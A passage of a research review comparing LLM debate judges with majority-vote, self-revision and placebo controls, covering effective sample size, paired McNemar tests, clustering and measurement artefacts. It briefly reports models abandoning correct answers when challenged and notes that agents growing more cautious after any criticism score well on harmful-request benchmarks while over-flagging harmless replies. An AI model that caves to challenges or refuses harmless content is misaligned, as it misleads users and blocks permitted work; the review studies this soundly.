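| Unlimited | 100% | 80.0% |

Nine votes raise accuracy on the easy items from 80% to 98% but lower it on the hard ones from 30% to 10%. Voting makes the judge's usual answer to an item come out nearly every time, so it lowers accuracy on items the judge usually gets wrong. This is also why the last row is slightly lower than the one before it.

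A common formula expresses the loss as an effective number of votes. If each pair of verdicts has errors with correlation ρ, then K verdicts are worth about

K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At ρ = 0.5, nine verdicts count as 9 / 5 = 1.8, and even an unlimited number would count as only 2. The formula comes from the variance of an average, so it is exact for mean scores and only a rough guide for majorities. In the example with easy and hard items, ρ is about 0.19, and nine verdicts count as about 3.6. Three independent verdicts would reach 78.4% and five would reach 83.7%, so the actual 80.4% is about where the formula puts it. It is too optimistic for very large votes, because it doesn't show that the hard items stay wrong however many verdicts the judge gives.

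Different role prompts don't necessarily make agents' errors independent. If the errors of every pair of agents in Ji's panel were as correlated as those of the advocate and the domain expert (0.67 to 0.93), the panel's three verdicts would count as between 1.05 and 1.3 independent verdicts.

Averaged scores have the same limit. Suppose a judge rates essays half a point too high on average, and its scores for the same essay vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The typical error (RMSE) of one score is √(0.5² + 0.8²) = 0.94. Averaging nine scores cuts the random part to 0.27 and the total to 0.57, but averaging more scores can't bring the total below the 0.5-point bias.

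Voting therefore removes noise but not shared bias. On the hard items, only three in ten verdicts are right, and they usually get outvoted. A debate could do better than voting if the agents who gave those verdicts persuaded the others, but the arithmetic can't show whether they would.

### Debate against equal numbers of votes

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran an early test in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They reran a well-known debate method on all 1,319 arithmetic problems in the GSM8K test set, using a long-outdated version of GPT-3.5. The original study had compared its debates with a vote over three answers, one per agent. But three agents that answer and then revise twice produce nine answers, so Huang and colleagues also ran votes over six and nine answers.

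| Answers used | Vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.7% (single answer) | – |
| 3 | 82.5% | – |
| 6 | 85.3% | 83.2% |
| 9 | 88.2% | 83.0% |

The debate scores half a point higher than a vote among three answers and more than five points lower than a vote among nine. Huang and colleagues conclude that debate is mainly another way to make answers consistent, with the model settling disagreements instead of a program counting votes.

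Ferreira and colleagues' results on newer open-weight models show where the overall near-tie between debate and nine votes comes from. The votes used the same range of temperatures as the debates. Each model answered 100 questions per task, and the table averages over the 23 models.

| Task | One agent | Debate | Nine votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic expressions | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| GSM8K | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
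| MMLU (academic questions) | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Debate beats one agent by 3.3 to 6.6 points on the last three tasks, but none of these gains remains when it is compared with nine votes. The differences on the first three tasks are within the noise, and the vote wins by 2.3 points on CommonsenseQA. This comparison favors debate because the two methods were matched only on generated tokens, and a control matched on total tokens could have had many more than nine votes.

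The averages hide large differences between models. On GSM8K, the debate beat the vote by 15 points with Mistral-7B and lost by 7 with Llama-3.2-3B. With 100 questions per model, some of this is chance, but the variation is a good reason to run the vote on the model in use. Harder questions didn't favour debate either. The vote led by 2.0 points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the two were within a point once both had enough room to reason.

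They also found that sampling at a range of temperatures from 0.5 to 1.0 instead of a fixed 1.0 made almost no difference, so the control doesn't need an elaborate temperature scheme. Personas lowered the debate's average from 84.4% to 81.9%. They did the most harm in teams whose personas were nearly identical, lowering scores by 4 to 7 points on the three tasks with room to improve. The personas were odd characters, such as a Roman jurist and a Zen master who speaks in riddles, so the result may not apply to a critic or a defender in a debate judge. Still, when the vote uses the debaters' role prompts, a second vote with a plain prompt is worth running.

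### Mixed teams

Ferreira and colleagues found that debate scored slightly lower than voting even when the agents ran on different models, which should make debate more useful. They compared debates among 80 teams of three different models with votes by the same teams, using three answers from each model. The debates averaged 88.4% and the votes 89.4%, a difference of 1.04 points (95% interval 0.52 to 1.61). On a second set of questions, debate trailed by 0.93 points. The debates did correct some errors, and on some tasks weak teams beat their own best member by more than 10 points. But votes by the same teams beat that member by even more, so the benefit came from having several models, as it may in a jury of different judges.

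The vote can also give better models more weight. When Ferreira and colleagues weighted each vote by the model's accuracy alone, without debate, the debate's deficit grew to 1.35 points. The weights came from the first set of questions and worked just as well on the second. An experimenter with a mixed team of models can estimate such weights on development data at no extra cost.

Debate clearly won in one configuration. Teams of five agents on four models, with the weakest model used twice, beat a vote of fifteen by 2.80 points on MMLU (interval 0.9 to 4.6). Perhaps the duplicated weak model hurts a vote more because its answers always count twice, while in a debate both copies can switch to a stronger model's answer. But this is one of twenty combinations of team type and task, and at the 95% level about one would stand out by chance. The same teams lost to the vote by 1.25 points on GSM8K.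 Ferreira and colleagues call the MMLU result the only win for debate, though their tables also show teams of three strong models beating their votes by 0.44 points. These wins are worth trying to repeat, but they aren't a good reason to choose debate.

### Does an exchange raise expected accuracy?

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) offer a theoretical explanation for these ties in *Debate or Vote*. They argue that majority voting accounts for most of the gains credited to debate, because exchanging arguments doesn't raise an agent's expected accuracy. In their model, an agent's belief in the right answer is a martingale, meaning that it can rise or fall at each step but its expected next value equals its present value.

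This could happen, for example, if three judges each have a 70% chance of being right and, in every round, each one copies the verdict of a randomly chosen member of the group. Individual verdicts may change, but the expected share of right ones stays at 70%. Eventually all three give the same verdict, which is right 70% of the time. A majority vote before the discussion would have been right 78.4% of the time, so here the discussion removes the advantage of having three judges.

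The martingale argument depends on how agents change their minds. In the example, a verdict spreads according to how many agents hold it, whether or not the reasoning for it is good. If every judge adopted the majority verdict instead, each one's accuracy would rise from 70% to 78.4%. That breaks the martingale but only matches the accuracy of a vote without discussion. To beat the vote, agents must change their minds more readily when the reasoning against them is right. The martingale argument also doesn't cover agents with different documents or other private information, who can learn from one another.

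Published debates fit the martingale in some cases and not in others. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, recorded how often agents abandoned right answers and corrected wrong ones in debates among ten copies of the same model. Before the last round on MMLU-Hard, a set of difficult academic questions, about 60% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B were right (a share that follows from their published rates). The agents then abandoned 12.9% of their right answers and corrected 18.9% of their wrong ones. Bertalanič and Fortuna call this a net improvement because the second rate is higher. But there were more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct:

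lost: 0.60 × 12.9 ≈ 7.7 points; gained: 0.40 × 18.9 ≈ 7.6 points.

The exchange left average accuracy almost unchanged, as expected under the martingale. But on GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with large and unusual numbers, the same model gained about 9.4 points and lost about 3.5 in the last round, while Ministral-3-8B gained about 9 and lost about 13. Expected accuracy can therefore move in either direction.

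The debates that Ferreira and colleagues ran also improved answers on average. Agents corrected a wrong answer in 7.6% of cases and changed a right one to a wrong one in 4.0%. In ten mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% after the first exchange, then stayed about the same through the fifth round. This contradicts a strict martingale, but agents that simply follow the majority would produce a similar improvement. The exchange also required three more answers, which the team could have used as three more votes.

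### Which items does a debate help with?

An average can hide whether debate succeeds on the questions that voting gets wrong. Across all 300 MuSiQue questions in Hu and colleagues' results, debate with Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 47 questions that the vote got wrong, but missed 37 that the vote got right. With Ministral 3 8B, debate corrected 27 of the vote's errors and missed 33 questions that the vote got right.

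The most interesting questions are those where all three votes agree on a wrong answer, because more votes are unlikely to help there. Llama's votes were unanimous on 127 questions. Debate corrected 17 of the 61 wrong answers (28%) and made 18 of the 66 right ones wrong (27%), so it was about as likely to overturn a correct consensus as an incorrect one. A debate that changed answers without regard to whether they were right would produce the same pattern.

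The abstract makes the result sound more favourable to debate. It reports that 66% of the helpful debates were on questions where the vote was unanimous and wrong. In the detailed results, that 66% also includes questions where only two of the three votes agreed, and the share with a unanimous vote is 36%.

Hu and colleagues also calculated how well a perfect selector would do if it always chose correctly between the vote and the debate. With Llama, it would reach 56.0%, 12.3 points above the better of the two methods. Some of that gain must come from ordinary variation between runs, because a perfect selector choosing between two separate votes would also gain. Running a second vote would show how much of the gain comes from that variation.

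A practical selector, which started a debate only when all three votes differed, did much worse. It raised accuracy over the better method by 1.3 points with Llama and 1.7 with Ministral, and both intervals include zero. Disagreement among the votes was a fairly good sign that a debate would do little harm, but it missed most of the questions that needed one. For a judge with two labels, the closest equivalent is a nearly even split among nine votes, and whether debate helps more in those cases is worth testing.

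### Self-revision needs a neutral prompt

A vote controls for the number of verdicts but doesn't let agents reconsider them. Self-revision does, but its result depends heavily on how the revision prompt is worded. Hu and colleagues showed Llama its unanimous answer to each of those 127 questions, asked for one reason it might be wrong, and then asked whether to change or keep it. The model changed all 127 answers, including the 66 that had been right. It may have been giving in to the challenge or just completing the requested format. Almost any debate would look good compared with a self-revision control that used this prompt.

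Huang and colleagues had similar trouble with gentler prompts. When GPT-3.5 reviewed its own answers to CommonsenseQA, accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1%. With Llama-2-70B on GSM8K, one round of review lowered accuracy from 62.0% to between 43.5% and 58.0%, depending on the prompt's wording. Some earlier studies that reported gains stopped the revisions as soon as the answer matched the known solution, which no judge could do in practice.

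In another case, self-correction made up for an unclear first prompt. The task was to write text containing a list of given concepts, and a published method had raised its score from 44% to 67% through self-correction. The instruction to include every concept was clear in the feedback prompt but not in the first one. When Huang and colleagues put it in the first prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8%, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1%. Debate can raise scores in the same way if the agents' later prompts explain the task better than the first.

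The neutral choice is to give the single agent the debate's revision prompt without the other agents' messages. The prompt should keep the reminder that the earlier answer may be right or wrong, and the option to leave that answer unchanged.

### A placebo for the other agents' messages

Bertalanič and Fortuna built their self-revision control in this way and added a placebo. They used teams of ten agents on each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In the debate, each agent revised its answer twice, each time after seeing its own previous answer and shortened explanations from the nine others. In the self-revision control, agents also revised twice but saw only their own answers. The placebo gave each agent explanations that other agents had written for unrelated problems. A plurality vote decided the final answer in all three versions, so the self-revision results include the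 benefit of voting. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Questions | Model | One answer | Debate | Placebo | Self-revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6 | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 |
| GSM-Hard | Ministral-3-8B | 24.7 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 |
| GSM-Hard | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7 | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 |
| MMLU-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3 | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 |
| MMLU-Hard | Ministral-3-8B | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
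| MMLU-Hard | Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0 | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 |

Self-revision beats debate in all six rows and uses a third to a half as many tokens. In the first row, debate scores 33 points higher than a single answer, but agents that never interact score 35 points higher. Without this control, the gain would appear to come from debate. Explanations of unrelated problems also work better than relevant ones in five of the six rows.

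The placebo isn't completely inert. Its explanations are coherent reasoning, so they might remind an agent of a useful method or format. They also can't pull the agents towards the same answer, so the final vote combines more independent answers, which is partly why the placebo beats debate. On GSM-Hard, an average of 83.5% of the Qwen agents agreed after the debate, compared with 71.4% after the placebo.

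The gain from revision is suspiciously large. On GSM-Hard, all ten Qwen agents were wrong at first on 60% of the problems, so no vote over their first answers could have scored above 40%. After two rounds of self-revision, the vote reached 61%. The first prompt asked for at most four lines of working, and the revision prompt didn't repeat that limit. Some of the gain probably comes from removing a poor instruction, as in the writing task that Huang and colleagues re-examined. This doesn't affect the comparison between debate and self-revision, because both used the same prompts.

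Some of the smaller differences are fragile. All the results except Qwen's on GSM-Hard rest on 100 questions, each run three times. When Bertalanič and Fortuna raised the temperature from 0.4 to 0.7, Qwen's debate moved ahead of self-revision on MMLU-Hard, 61.7% to 60.0%, though the difference could be chance. Their claim that one agent with a longer allowance does about as well as the debate doesn't hold on every benchmark. With Qwen, the single agent scored 66.7% on MMLU-Hard, better than the debate, but 43.5% on GSM-Hard, 15 points below it. The safest reading is that debate never clearly beat self-revision in these tests and sometimes did much worse.

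If the placebo for a debate judge is a set of arguments about an unrelated pair of chatbot answers, an argument that ends with a verdict for the second answer could push the judge towards the second answer in the pair it is actually judging. The experimenter should either remove the verdicts from the unrelated arguments or include equal numbers of verdicts for the first and second answers.

### When debate beats self-critique

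Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2025), in *RedDebate*, report the opposite result on a different task. Their agents answer harmful requests and try to make their own replies safer. In one team, the agents ran on Mistral-7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3.5-mini, and in the other on Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3-8B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation. The safety classifier LlamaGuard labelled every reply, and the error rate is the share it labelled unsafe. These are the error rates on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, so lower is better:

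| Method | First team | Second team |
|---|---|---|
| One reply | 38.7% | 44.4% |
| Self-revision | 32.9% | 37.0% |
| Debate among peers | 28.8% | 34.7% |
| Debate with a questioner | 21.0% | 28.9% |
| Self-critique with written rules | 15.4% | 8.3% |
| Debate with a questioner and text memory | 15.2% | 6.4% |

The questioner is an extra GPT-4o-mini agent that asks the others for evidence and points out gaps. The memory stores lessons from earlier debates in which LlamaGuard found an unsafe reply.

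Asad and colleagues argue that the gains aren't just a result of extra computation. Because debaters wrote more than self-critics did, the researchers let the self-critics keep revising until both had generated about the same number of tokens. The debate still had lower error rates. But the debate in this test almost certainly had the memory, since the table shows that self-critique beats the questioner debate without memory by a wide margin on HarmBench. If so, the test compares fixed written rules with lessons learned from the labels of LlamaGuard, which also does the final scoring, and the memory could explain the whole advantage. On CoSafe, a set of less direct requests, the questioner debate without memory did beat self-critique, with error rates of 4.5% against 8.1% for the first team and 5.8% against 11.2% for the second. That is better evidence for debate, though the debate still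 had GPT-4o-mini's help. Asad and colleagues report that a weaker open model in that role also produced gains.

The researchers' comparison with independent samples is weak. Taking more samples can't be expected to change their average error rate, yet the researchers conclude that more sampling does little because the average was 42.8% with three samples per request and 42.7% with five. A real control would choose among the samples, for example by having the model pick its safest reply. When the researchers counted a request as safe if any of five samples was safe, the error rate was 29.7%, close to the debate's 28.9%. Reaching 29.7% would require perfect selection, so a real selector would do somewhat worse.

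The comparison between self-revision and peer debate is cleaner because neither has rules, memory or a questioner. Debate lowers the error rate by 4.1 points in the first team and 2.3 in the second. Most of the first team's gain comes from Mistral, whose error rate falls from 48.5% to 37.2% when it can read replies from safer models. Llama's error rate rises from 19.1% when it revises alone to 21.3% in the debate. Anyone who can run this team would get safer replies from Llama alone than from the average debater, even when a questioner helps the debaters.

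This result conflicts with Bertalanič and Fortuna's partly because the teams of agents differ. Ten copies of one model gain little from seeing each other's answers, while an unsafe model can imitate a safer one. The measures also differ, because one study scores the answer chosen by a vote and the other scores each reply separately. A debate that makes agents more alike can make a vote less accurate, but it lowers the average error rate whenever the worse agents move towards the better ones.

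The task may matter most. Refusing always counts as safe on HarmBench, so an agent that becomes more cautious after any criticism will score better, even if the criticism is wrong. A judge that did the same would label more harmless replies as unsafe and agree with people less often.

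## Testing the difference and catching artefacts

Suppose a debate judge and a vote control share a model, a set of instructions and a token budget. Both judge the same 1,000 items, and the debate gets 80% right while the vote gets 78%. The 2-point gain could still be luck, or it could come from something unrelated to judgment, such as replies that stop before the verdict or a program that extracts the wrong verdict from them.

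### Analysing the verdicts in pairs

Because both judges read the same items, the experimenter can compare them item by item:

| | Vote right | Vote wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Debate right | 730 | 70 |
| Debate wrong | 50 | 150 |

The 730 items that both judges got right and the 150 that both got wrong don't favour either judge. McNemar's test therefore uses only the 120 discordant items, on which exactly one judge was right. If the judges were equally good, these items would split like coin tosses. With b items right only under debate and c right only under the vote,

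z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = 20 / √120 ≈ 1.83,

which gives a p-value of about 0.07. Equally good judges would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time. The standard error of the difference, over n items, is

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n ≈ 1.09 points,

so the 95% interval runs from about −0.1 to 4.1 points.

Treating the two scores as separate samples would give a standard error of 1.82 points and an interval from −1.6 to 5.6. Matching the precision of the paired analysis would then take nearly three times as many items. Pairing improves precision without requiring more data, as Miller notes in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). The improvement comes from the two systems tending to do worse on the same items.

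The z formula is an approximation. An exact version of the test calculates the coin-toss probabilities directly, and here it gives a p-value of about 0.08. The choice between them can matter near the usual limit of 0.05. For one pair of models in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026), the approximate p-value is 0.049 and the exact one is 0.054. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses the exact test when there are fewer than 25 discordant items and a corrected approximation otherwise. Any such rule works if the experimenter chooses it before seeing the results.

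The exact test also shows when a study is too small to reach significance. Five discordant items that all favour the debate give p = 2 × 0.5⁵ = 0.0625, so reaching 0.05 takes at least six. In the original *ChatEval* test, the GPT-3.5 debate had a net gain of five correct verdicts over 80 questions, which can't be significant at that level whatever the individual verdicts were. If the debate corrected five errors and introduced none, p is 0.0625, and if it also introduced errors, p is higher.

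A planned study can avoid this problem by estimating its size first. If d is the expected share of discordant items and δ the smallest gain worth detecting, an 80% chance of detecting it takes about

n = [(1.96·√d + 0.84·√(d − δ²)) / δ]²

items. For d = 0.12 and δ = 0.02, that is about 2,350, more than twice the size of the example. *Judging the Judges* (2026), which compares ways of prompting a judge on 400 items, gives a rule of 40 to 50 discordant pairs. But the split matters as much as the number. Forty-five discordant items are significant when they split 30 to 15 and not when they split 29 to 16, and a 30–15 split on 400 items is already a gain of nearly 4 points.

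### Run-to-run noise

A judge that samples its replies will give different verdicts on a second run. According to *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, one model's results can differ between two runs by more than the reported gap between two models. The experimenter can measure this variation by running the control twice and comparing the runs as if they came from different judges. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test of this kind, in which the true difference is zero. If the test regularly finds a "significant" difference, the analysis is flawed.

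The experimenter can also use the null run to decide how to make the experiment more precise. If two runs of the control disagree on 100 of the 1,000 items, much of the disagreement between debate and vote is probably sampling noise, and running both judges several times will help. If they disagree on only 10, the experimenter needs more items. Miller gives an example where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across items. Averaging two answers per item cuts the variance of the score by a third, and averaging four cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds. Repeated runs produce fractional scores, so the analysis uses the standard error of the paired differences instead of McNemar's test.

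### Why a null result isn't equality

A p-value of 0.07 doesn't show that the debate and the vote are equally good, because the interval still includes gains of up to 4 points. To claim equality, the experimenter has to define a margin, the largest difference that wouldn't matter in practice, and show that the true difference lies within it. The usual method is to run two one-sided tests at the 5% level, which gives the same answer as checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies within the margin.

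In the example, the 90% interval runs from 0.2 to 3.8 points. The two-sided test does not show a gain from debate, and the interval extends past the 2-point margin, so the result does not show equality within that margin either. If the judges were equal and disagreed on 12% of items, it would take about 2,570 items to have an 80% chance of showing this. Showing only that debate adds less than 2 points would take about 1,860 items, because only the upper limit of the interval matters.

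The margin should be based on the decision the study will inform, and chosen before the experimenter sees the interval, because afterwards it's always possible to find a margin that fits. Suppose the debate costs an extra $300 per 100,000 items and each wrong verdict costs 50 cents to correct. The debate breaks even if it prevents 600 errors, so the margin is 0.6 percentage points. Showing equality to within that margin would take nearly 29,000 items. Many studies can't afford that many, and they should report the interval and leave the question open.

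### Many replies to one goal

McNemar's test assumes that the items are independent. In the jailbreak benchmark HAJailBench, 11,100 replies answer just 100 harmful goals, or 111 replies per goal. If a debate judge is unusually good at recognising bomb-making advice, it will gain on many replies at once, and they shouldn't all count as separate evidence. With m replies per goal and a correlation of ρ between the results for two replies to the same goal, the effective number of items is

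n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Assuming ρ = 0.05, the 11,100 replies carry about as much information as 11,100 / 6.5 ≈ 1,700 independent items. The standard error is then about 2.5 times what a formula that treats the replies as independent gives. More replies to the same goals could not raise the effective number above 100 / 0.05 = 2,000, so a larger benchmark needs more goals.

The relevant ρ is the correlation between the paired differences, not between the judges' separate scores. It may be small, since pairing removes much of what makes a goal hard for both judges, but even a small value matters. If the 1,000 items in the running example were ten replies to each of 100 goals, again with ρ = 0.05, the interval would widen to span −0.6 to 4.6. Miller found that clustering in real benchmarks multiplied the standard error of a single score by 1.10 for one set of reading questions and by 3.05 for another.

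Repeated trials of the same item also need to be grouped in the analysis. Ji ran every item under all six speaking orders of the three agents and grouped the six results by item when calculating the intervals. Laddha and colleagues collected 64,824 judgments per configuration from about 32,400 questions, each answered by two student models. They set a significance threshold of half a point, treating all the judgments as independent and the judges as unpaired. Ignoring the repeated questions makes the test too lenient, while ignoring the pairing makes it too strict, so the right threshold is hard to guess without the item-level data.

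The experimenter should group by whatever the conclusion is meant to generalise over. Ferreira and colleagues grouped by team when comparing debates and votes among mixed teams, so their interval describes new teams on the same questions. Only their second question set tests whether the result holds for new questions. For HAJailBench, grouping by goal supports a claim about new goals, but a claim about new chatbots would rest on only eleven configurations.

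### A bootstrap for κ

McNemar's test compares accuracy, so a difference in Cohen's κ needs another method. Miller considers the bootstrap (resampling the data many times to see how much a result varies) unnecessary for ordinary averages, but useful for more complicated estimates. κ is one, because its chance correction depends on the whole set of labels. For data grouped by goal, the steps are:

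1. List every item with its goal, the human label and both judges' verdicts.
2. Draw 100 goals at random with replacement. Include every reply to each goal drawn, and include them twice if the goal comes up twice.
3. Calculate κ for each judge on this sample, including the chance agreement, and record the difference.
4. Repeat 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the recorded differences is the interval.

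Drawing single replies instead of goals would make the interval too narrow. Resampling each judge's verdicts separately would throw away the pairing.

A rough calculation suggests that clustering doesn't threaten the main result on HAJailBench. With 1,700 effective items and an expected agreement of 0.5 (another assumption), the standard error of the difference between the zero-round and three-round κ values is about 0.026, even if we ignore the pairing. The gain of 0.16 is about six times that.

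### More than one comparison

Most studies compare debate with several controls, on several datasets or models. *Judging the Judges* reports seven McNemar tests without correcting for multiple comparisons. If there were no real effect in any of seven independent tests, at least one would still give p < 0.05 about 30% of the time. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of advertising in chatbot replies, adjusts its paired tests with the Holm procedure, which compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

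A study needs the correction if it claims that debate helps on at least one of seven datasets, since a single lucky result could support that claim. It doesn't need the correction to claim that debate beats both the vote and self-revision, because each test must reach 0.05 by itself.

### Artefacts and their remedies

A statistical test can't tell better judgment from a fault that affects one judge more than the other. Some faults make debate look worse than it is and others make it look better:

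| Artefact | Effect on the debate's measured gain | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts overflow the context window | Lowers it | Count empty replies by round, then rerun with a larger window |
| Replies hit the generation cap | Raises it if the control runs out of room, lowers it if the debaters do | Count cut-off replies for each judge and raise the cap |
| The parser picks up a quoted verdict | Usually lowers it | Require the verdict in a fixed form at the end |
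| Abstentions count as errors | Lowers it if only the debate may abstain | Give both judges the same options |
| Abstentions drop out of the score | Raises it if the debate skips hard items | Compare on shared items and report the abstention rate |
| Rounds or prompts chosen on the test set | Raises it | Choose on separate data |
| The decision threshold shifts | Either | Report recall by class and compare at a matched threshold |

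### Overflowing windows and generation caps

A debate's prompts grow every round, and some reasoning models write tens of thousands of tokens per turn. In the tests by Ferreira and colleagues, some transcripts filled the context window that the software had allotted, so the agents returned empty replies, which the scorer counted as wrong. This affected five of the 23 models. All five reason at length and had windows of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. When seven Qwen3.5-27B agents debated, 93% to 100% of the replies in the last round were empty on three of the tasks.

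With these runs included, debate trailed the vote by 1.84 points. Leaving them out reduced the deficit to 0.30, and rerunning them with a window of 131,000 tokens reduced it to 0.06. A software setting therefore caused nearly all of the apparent harm from debate. Rerunning is better than leaving runs out, because the affected runs all involve the same few models. Ferreira and colleagues recommend a window at least as large as agents × rounds × tokens per turn. When three of their own debates overflowed, Laddha and colleagues reran them with half the token cap and kept the results out of their main comparisons, because the cap could have caused a difference.

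A cap on generated tokens misled Ferreira and colleagues in the opposite direction. On GPQA Diamond, debate led the vote by 4 points in a pilot with seven models and by a non-significant 3.2 points with all 23. The software was supposed to allow reasoning models 40,960 thinking tokens, but it identified them by name and missed eight, which kept the default of 4,096. Single answers were often cut off mid-derivation, and for one model only 60% of the control's answers were readable. The cap affected debate less because in later rounds the models could build on each other's answers and finish sooner.

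With the full allowance, debate scored 54.3% and the vote 54.9%, a difference of −0.6 points (95% interval −2.2 to 1.0). This is evidence against a debate gain of more than about one point, which is a stronger result than failing to find a difference. In these corrected runs, the debate typically generated about 0.6 times as many tokens as the vote, so the vote had the larger budget by that measure.

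### Misread verdicts and abstentions

Debaters often quote each other before giving their own verdict. A parser that takes the first verdict it finds will misread "Agent 2 chose the first answer, but the second is better" as a vote for the first answer. Ferreira and colleagues took the last answer stated. Laddha and colleagues searched for six patterns in order, starting with the most explicit, a verdict in a marked box, and took the last match for each pattern. Their parser also has to avoid matching "correct" inside "incorrect". Taking the last match fails when an agent ends with a remark about its opponent's choice, so requiring the verdict on a separate final line is safer. The experimenter can then check the parser by reading 50 replies from each judge.

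The scoring of abstentions can reverse a result. Suppose the vote answers all 1,000 items and gets 800 right, while the debate abstains on 100 and gets 760 of the other 900 right. On those 900 items, the vote gets 765 right:

| Scoring rule | Debate | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Abstentions count as errors | 76.0% | 80.0% |
| Each judge scored on the items it answered | 84.4% | 80.0% |
| Both scored on the 900 shared items | 84.4% | 85.0% |

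*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) leaves abstentions and failed calls out of each judge's accuracy, so it compares judges only on pairs that both scored. This removes the false lead in the second row, but it does not penalise a judge for missing verdicts. Counting abstentions as errors is reasonable if users need a verdict on every item and both judges were allowed to abstain. A cleaner design lets neither judge abstain.

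### Choosing on the test set

An experimenter who tries six versions of a debate and reports the best will find a gain even if all six are only as good as the control. In the running example, if the versions disagree with each other about as often as the debate disagrees with the vote, the best of six would beat the control by about 1 point on average through luck, which is half the gain under test. An ordinary McNemar test on the winner doesn't correct for this.

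Choosing on development data avoids this, but clustered data has to be split by goal. If some replies to a goal are in the development set and others are in the test set, the experimenter can tune the prompts to the test goals without noticing.

### Better judgment or a different threshold?

A debate can also change how much evidence a judge needs before it calls a reply unsafe. Consider a hypothetical pair of judges that differ in this way, tested once on data in which half the replies are unsafe and once on data in which 5% are:

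| | Control | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Recall for unsafe replies | 60% | 80% |
| Recall for safe replies | 95% | 85% |
| Accuracy, half unsafe | 77.5% | 82.5% |
| κ, half unsafe | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy, 5% unsafe | 93.3% | 84.8% |
| κ, 5% unsafe | 0.44 | 0.29 |

The debate wins clearly on the balanced data and loses badly on the other set, though its recall hasn't changed. κ doesn't prevent the reversal. The measure d′ from signal detection theory helps to separate sensitivity from strictness:

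d′ = Φ⁻¹(recall for unsafe) + Φ⁻¹(recall for safe),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into the matching point on a standard bell curve. It assumes that the judge's internal scores for safe and unsafe replies form two bell curves of equal width. Here d′ is 1.9 for both judges, so the control could probably get the same results as the debate by flagging replies more readily.

Ji attributes the recall shifts mostly to strictness. This fits the RAGTruth results, where d′ barely changes, from 0.83 for the single judge to 0.85 for the panel. On VitaminC, d′ rises from 1.88 to 2.28, so the panel also separated supported from unsupported claims better, though that could be because it used a different model from the single judge.

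A direct check is to compare the judges at the same rate of false alarms. If they give scores, the experimenter can choose each judge's cut-off on development data so that both wrongly flag, say, 10% of safe replies, and then compare how many unsafe replies they catch in the test. A vote among nine verdicts also has an adjustable cut-off, since it can flag a reply when three, four or five of them call it unsafe. If the debate produces only a label, the experimenter can set the vote's cut-off to match the debate's rate of false alarms.

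### What to disclose

Readers can check a matched comparison only if they have more than the final scores. Ferreira and colleagues calculated their token ratios by running every stored conversation through each model's own tokenizer, and anyone with the same files could repeat this. A report on a debate judge should publish:

- one row per item and judge, with the item's identifier, its goal or other group, the human label and the verdict
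- the raw text of every call, with the reason it stopped (finished, reached the cap or ran out of window)
- new input, reused input, thinking and other generated tokens for every call, including helper models and stopping checks
- the verdict after each round and every single verdict in the vote, so that readers can recompute smaller debates and votes
- context windows, generation caps, software versions and random seeds
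- the parser, the rules for ties and abstentions, and the number of empty, unreadable and abstaining replies for each judge
- the four counts in the paired table, the number of groups, the interval for the difference, and recall by class
- the development and test splits, every version tried, and the main comparison, margin and test as fixed before the final run
- the results of the null run.

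## What comparisons of debate judges have found

If a debate judge loses to a control that uses less compute, the result is valid even though their budgets differ. The two must still use the same model and equally good prompts, because a badly worded debate prompt can make debate lose. If the debate judge wins, the budgets must match too, since extra compute could explain the win.

The table covers studies in which the debate produces a judgment, including several from earlier sections. Higher values are better for κ and F1, and lower values are better for RMSE and inconsistency.

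| Study | Debate compared with | Result for the debate | Same model? | Equal prompts and inputs? | Equal budget? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | One GPT-3.5 judge | +6.2 points | Yes | No, only the debaters had roles | No, debate used more |
| Lin and colleagues | Zero-round variant, Qwen3-14B | κ +0.16 | Yes | Yes | No, debate cost 3.3 times as much |
| Suleymanov and colleagues | Vote, on two models | F1 equal on one, +0.03 on the other | Yes | No, only the debaters had the policies | Not shown |
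| Burleigh, testing SAMRE | Rewritten single prompt | −1.4 points | Yes | No, the control's prompt was better | No, debate used more |
| Song and colleagues | One neutral judge, essays | RMSE +0.29 | Yes | No, strict and lenient roles | No, debate used more |
| Ji | GPT-5 mini alone | −4.4 to +8.5 points | No | No | No, debate used more |
| Laddha and colleagues, one model | One reasoned verdict | −0.69 to −2.57 points | Yes | Nearly | No, debate used more |
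| Laddha and colleagues, mixed teams | Strongest member | −2.07 and −3.29 points | Strongest member | Nearly | No, debate used more |
| Feng and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | One verdict | Inconsistency +0.21 and +0.27 | Yes | No, only the debaters had roles | No, debate used more |
| Feng and colleagues, Qwen3-30B-A3B | One verdict | Inconsistency +0.08 and −0.13 | Yes | No, only the debaters had roles | No, debate used more |
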